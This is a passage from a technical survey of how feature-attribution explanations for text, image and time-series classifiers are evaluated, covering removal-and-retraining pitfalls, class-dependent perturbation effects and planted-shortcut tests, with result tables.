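Some results suggest that the choice of editor matters a great deal. When words were chosen at random, the Pythia editors flipped about 30% of the instruction-tuned model's predictions on IMDB, while GPT-J flipped 55.5%. Whether erasure beats chance with GPT-J depends on the measure, because erasure flipped fewer predictions (46.0%) than random choice but needed slightly less masking on average.

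### Retraining examines a different model

ROAR retrains the network on the perturbed inputs so that the fillers are no longer unfamiliar, but the new network can learn to use whatever evidence remains. According to *GANMEX* (2020), ROAR indicates how well an explanation method finds the key features of the dataset rather than those of a particular model.

Suppose the words in the two-word example always match. The explained model uses word 1, so a correct explanation ranks it first. ROAR erases word 1 from every example and trains a new model, which learns to use word 2 and is still right every time. An explanation that wrongly ranks word 2 first gets the same result. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) make this argument about any two features that support equal accuracy in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* Hooker and colleagues had already noted that accuracy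 may not fall until every redundant feature is gone.

The opposite error is also possible. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) prove that an explanation with no information about the model can get a better ROAR score than one with a lot of information. In their example, the label depends only on the first of two features. An explanation that always ranks the first feature higher, regardless of the model, gets the best possible score. For text, a fixed list of opinion words might score well for the same reason.

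The same problem appeared in real image classifiers. Blurring an attribution map cannot add information about the model, because the blur uses only the map. Yet Gaussian blurring improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons, and another simple filter improved it in 74. ROAD, a variant designed to prevent the shape of the removed area from revealing the label, had the same weakness: the two filters improved its score in 78 and 76 comparisons.

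The reason seems to be that blurred maps select solid blocks of pixels. A few scattered pixels are easy to reconstruct from their neighbours, but removing a block removes whole details. When Song and colleagues removed a random half of the pixels from bird photographs, retrained networks were still 71% accurate. When they removed one random rectangle of the same size, accuracy was 28%, although neither choice of pixels was based on a model.

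Song and colleagues tested only images and caution that the bias may differ in other data. Time series seem vulnerable to it, since neighbouring readings duplicate each other much as neighbouring pixels do. If so, ROAR would give higher scores to learned masks with a smoothness penalty than to methods that pick out single readings.

Retraining can also leak the label. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) points out that the positions of the missing pixels give the new network an extra cue. Suppose an explanation always selects the last word of positive reviews and the first word of negative ones. A network retrained without those words could still classify the reviews by the position of the gap, so the explanation would look useless even if it were right.

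Removing features one after another has a related problem even without retraining. Zhou and colleagues imagine a model that answers "yes" if either of two features is present, and an input that has both. Whichever feature is removed first, the answer doesn't change, so the test treats that feature as unimportant.

### Test results that depend on the class

A model has to return some prediction even for an input that is entirely filler. If it treats a flat line as healthy, flattening parts of a healthy patient's record will not change the prediction, however accurate the explanation is. Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025), in *Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions*, looked for this effect with a measure called the degradation score:

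DS = average of [ output after removing the least important readings − output after removing the most important readings ]

The average covers increasing numbers of removed readings. A positive score means removing the top-ranked readings does more damage. The measure controls for harm the filler does regardless of position, because both terms have the same number of replaced readings.

Researchers tested five attribution methods on four public datasets, replacing readings in six ways, including with zeros, random noise and local averages. For a network trained on FordB, a dataset with two classes, the methods' faithfulness scores for class 0 stayed close to zero under all six replacements. The scores for class 1 varied widely and were often clearly positive, a difference that averaging over both classes would have hidden.

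To expose such gaps, Baer and colleagues subtract a penalty:

class-adjusted score = mean DS − α · ½ | DS₁ − DS₀ |

DS₁ and DS₀ are the average scores for the two classes, and α sets the strength of the penalty. With α = 1 and classes of equal size, the formula gives the score of the worse class. If one class scores 1 and the other 0, the result is 0 instead of the average of 0.5. After this adjustment, most scores fell towards or below zero, and the rules with the best averages often had the largest gaps between classes.

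Baer and colleagues also replaced readings with constants from −2 to 2, and the best constant varied with the dataset and the network. They hypothesize that each network associates certain values with certain classes, which would explain the variation. This matches the missingness bias that Jain and colleagues found in image classifiers. In practice, the larger class in an unbalanced dataset dominates the average and can therefore determine which explanation appears more faithful.

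A gap between classes might instead mean that the explanations are better for one class. Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?*, investigated this with artificial series of 150 readings. Each series was random noise with one pattern added at a random position: a level shift, a pulse, a sine wave or a rising trend. The pattern was either twice as strong or twice as long in class 1 as in class 0, which gave eight datasets. Because they knew where the pattern was, they could check directly whether high scores fell on it.

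By that check, explanations were better for class 1 in seven of the eight datasets, but by the degradation score they were better for class 0 in six. The rank correlation between the two measures, averaged over the examples in each class, ranged from −0.18 to 0.291. The measures disagreed even though the removal tests used a fairly realistic filler (zeros or noise similar to the background).

This is a serious warning about removal tests, but the known positions are not a perfect standard either. A network may recognize a short pattern by using readings from where a longer one would have continued, which is outside the marked region. Baer and colleagues also note that a network may use only the edge of a level shift, in which case a faithful explanation would highlight two readings and miss the rest of the region. Part of the disagreement may therefore come from the positions they counted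 as correct.

### Planting the evidence

A cleaner way to know what a model uses is to train it on data where only one feature predicts the label. Zhou and colleagues replace the labels in a dataset with random ones, so that nothing in the original inputs predicts them, and then add a mark to the inputs that depends on the new label. If a model trained on this data is nearly always right, it must be using the mark, so a faithful explanation should give the mark almost all of the attribution.

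The argument still works for two classes when some of the original labels are left in place. If each label stays the same with probability r and flips otherwise, a model that ignores the mark can be right no more often than the larger of r and 1 − r. A model with 95% accuracy when r = 0.6 must therefore be using the mark.

Zhou and colleagues mainly tested image methods this way, and none of them consistently passed. LIME and similar methods detected a watermark more easily when it was present than when the model relied on its absence. Blanking part of a picture can hide a watermark but cannot create one. Occluding text has the same limit, since a model may classify a review as positive because it contains no complaint. A realistic replacement could add a complaint, but the score would then go to the words it replaced.

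In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) leave most of a text dataset intact and add 20% more examples, each containing made-up tokens that determine its label. In the simplest version, the token "#0" means class 0 and "#1" means class 1. In another, a third token must also be present, and in the last, the label depends on which of the two tokens comes first. Real models learn similar shortcuts, such as sentiment classifiers that largely ignore the rest of a review if it contains a rating like "7 / 10".

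Before any explanation was tested, the models had to pass two checks. A model trained with the shortcut had to be almost always right on new texts containing it, and an ordinary model had to do no better than chance on those texts. The models trained with the shortcut scored at least 99.7%, and the ordinary ones scored 50%.

The table shows the share of planted tokens that each method ranked at the top for BERT, averaged over three datasets. LIME used 3,000 altered copies of each text.

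| Shortcut | LIME with unknown tokens | LIME with mask tokens | Gradient norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| One token | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Token that counts only with another | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.95 |
| Order of two tokens | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.99 |

The choice of filler therefore affects whether an explanation finds evidence that the model certainly uses. Unknown tokens did better than mask tokens in seven of the nine combinations of dataset and shortcut, and deleting words did worst on average. Bastings and colleagues suggest that this is because BERT's fine-tuning data contained unknown tokens but not masks. This agrees with the finding that training on masked inputs makes occlusion more faithful, although they did not test it separately.

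The best method also depended on the model, so a method that does well on one architecture still needs testing on others. On an LSTM, gradient norms found about half of the tokens in the two-token shortcuts, while LIME with unknown tokens found 66% to 85%.

Zhou and Shah planted three kinds of clue in movie reviews with random labels. They inserted one opinion word, inserted a sentence, or changed common words throughout the text. In the third kind, for example, every article became "a" in one class and "the" in the other. The table shows the share of clue words that each method ranked at the top.

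| Method | Inserted word | Inserted sentence | Changed words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out, deletion | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.40 |
| LIME | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| SHAP | 0.98 | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| Gradient norm | 0.91 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Random | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.27 |

Leave-one-out was perfect on inserted words but only a little better than chance on changed ones. Deletion suits inserted words unusually well because it restores an ordinary review. The changed words made up 27% of each text and all carried the same clue, so removing one left plenty of others. Replacing a single "the" with "a" would probably not have helped much either.

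Zhou and Shah also point out that removing words from a review of one class does not produce a review of the other. Replacing every "the" with "a" would, but it requires changing many words at once, and someone must already suspect that the articles matter.

Neither of these text experiments tested explanations that draw replacement words from a language model. Even if they had, they would not have revealed the low scores that such explanations give to predictable words, because a randomly placed "#0" or "terrible" cannot be predicted from the rest of the review. A harder test would plant a clue that is predictable from its context, such as the middle word of a fixed phrase.

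Planted clues are simple, so a method that finds them may still miss the subtler evidence that models use in practice. *AttributionLab* (2023) uses a fully synthetic test environment to be certain of the right answer, and acknowledges that its settings may seem primitive next to real data and networks. Failing such a test is more informative than passing it, because a method that misses a clue the model certainly uses is unlikely to reliably find similar clues in ordinary data.

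### What each test can decide

| Test | What a good result supports | What it cannot settle |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion test, comprehensiveness, sufficiency | The ranking predicts how this model responds to this replacement rule | Whether the model responded to lost information or to the filler |
| Editor that flips the prediction | Rewriting the top words realistically can change the answer | Whether the model had relied on the original words |
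| ROAR | The removed parts held information about the label that the rest did not | Whether the explained model used that information |
| Known pattern in an artificial series | High scores fall where the classes differ | Whether the network used the whole pattern |
| Planted evidence | The method can find this kind of clue in this kind of model | Whether it finds subtler or more predictable clues |

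A removal test comparing occlusion with realistic replacement should use at least one removal rule that neither explanation was built with, and it should report each class separately. If the rule changes which explanation scores better, the test has not identified the more faithful one. Zhou and colleagues recommend that, before explaining a real model, researchers train a similar one on data with a planted clue and check that the chosen method finds the clue.
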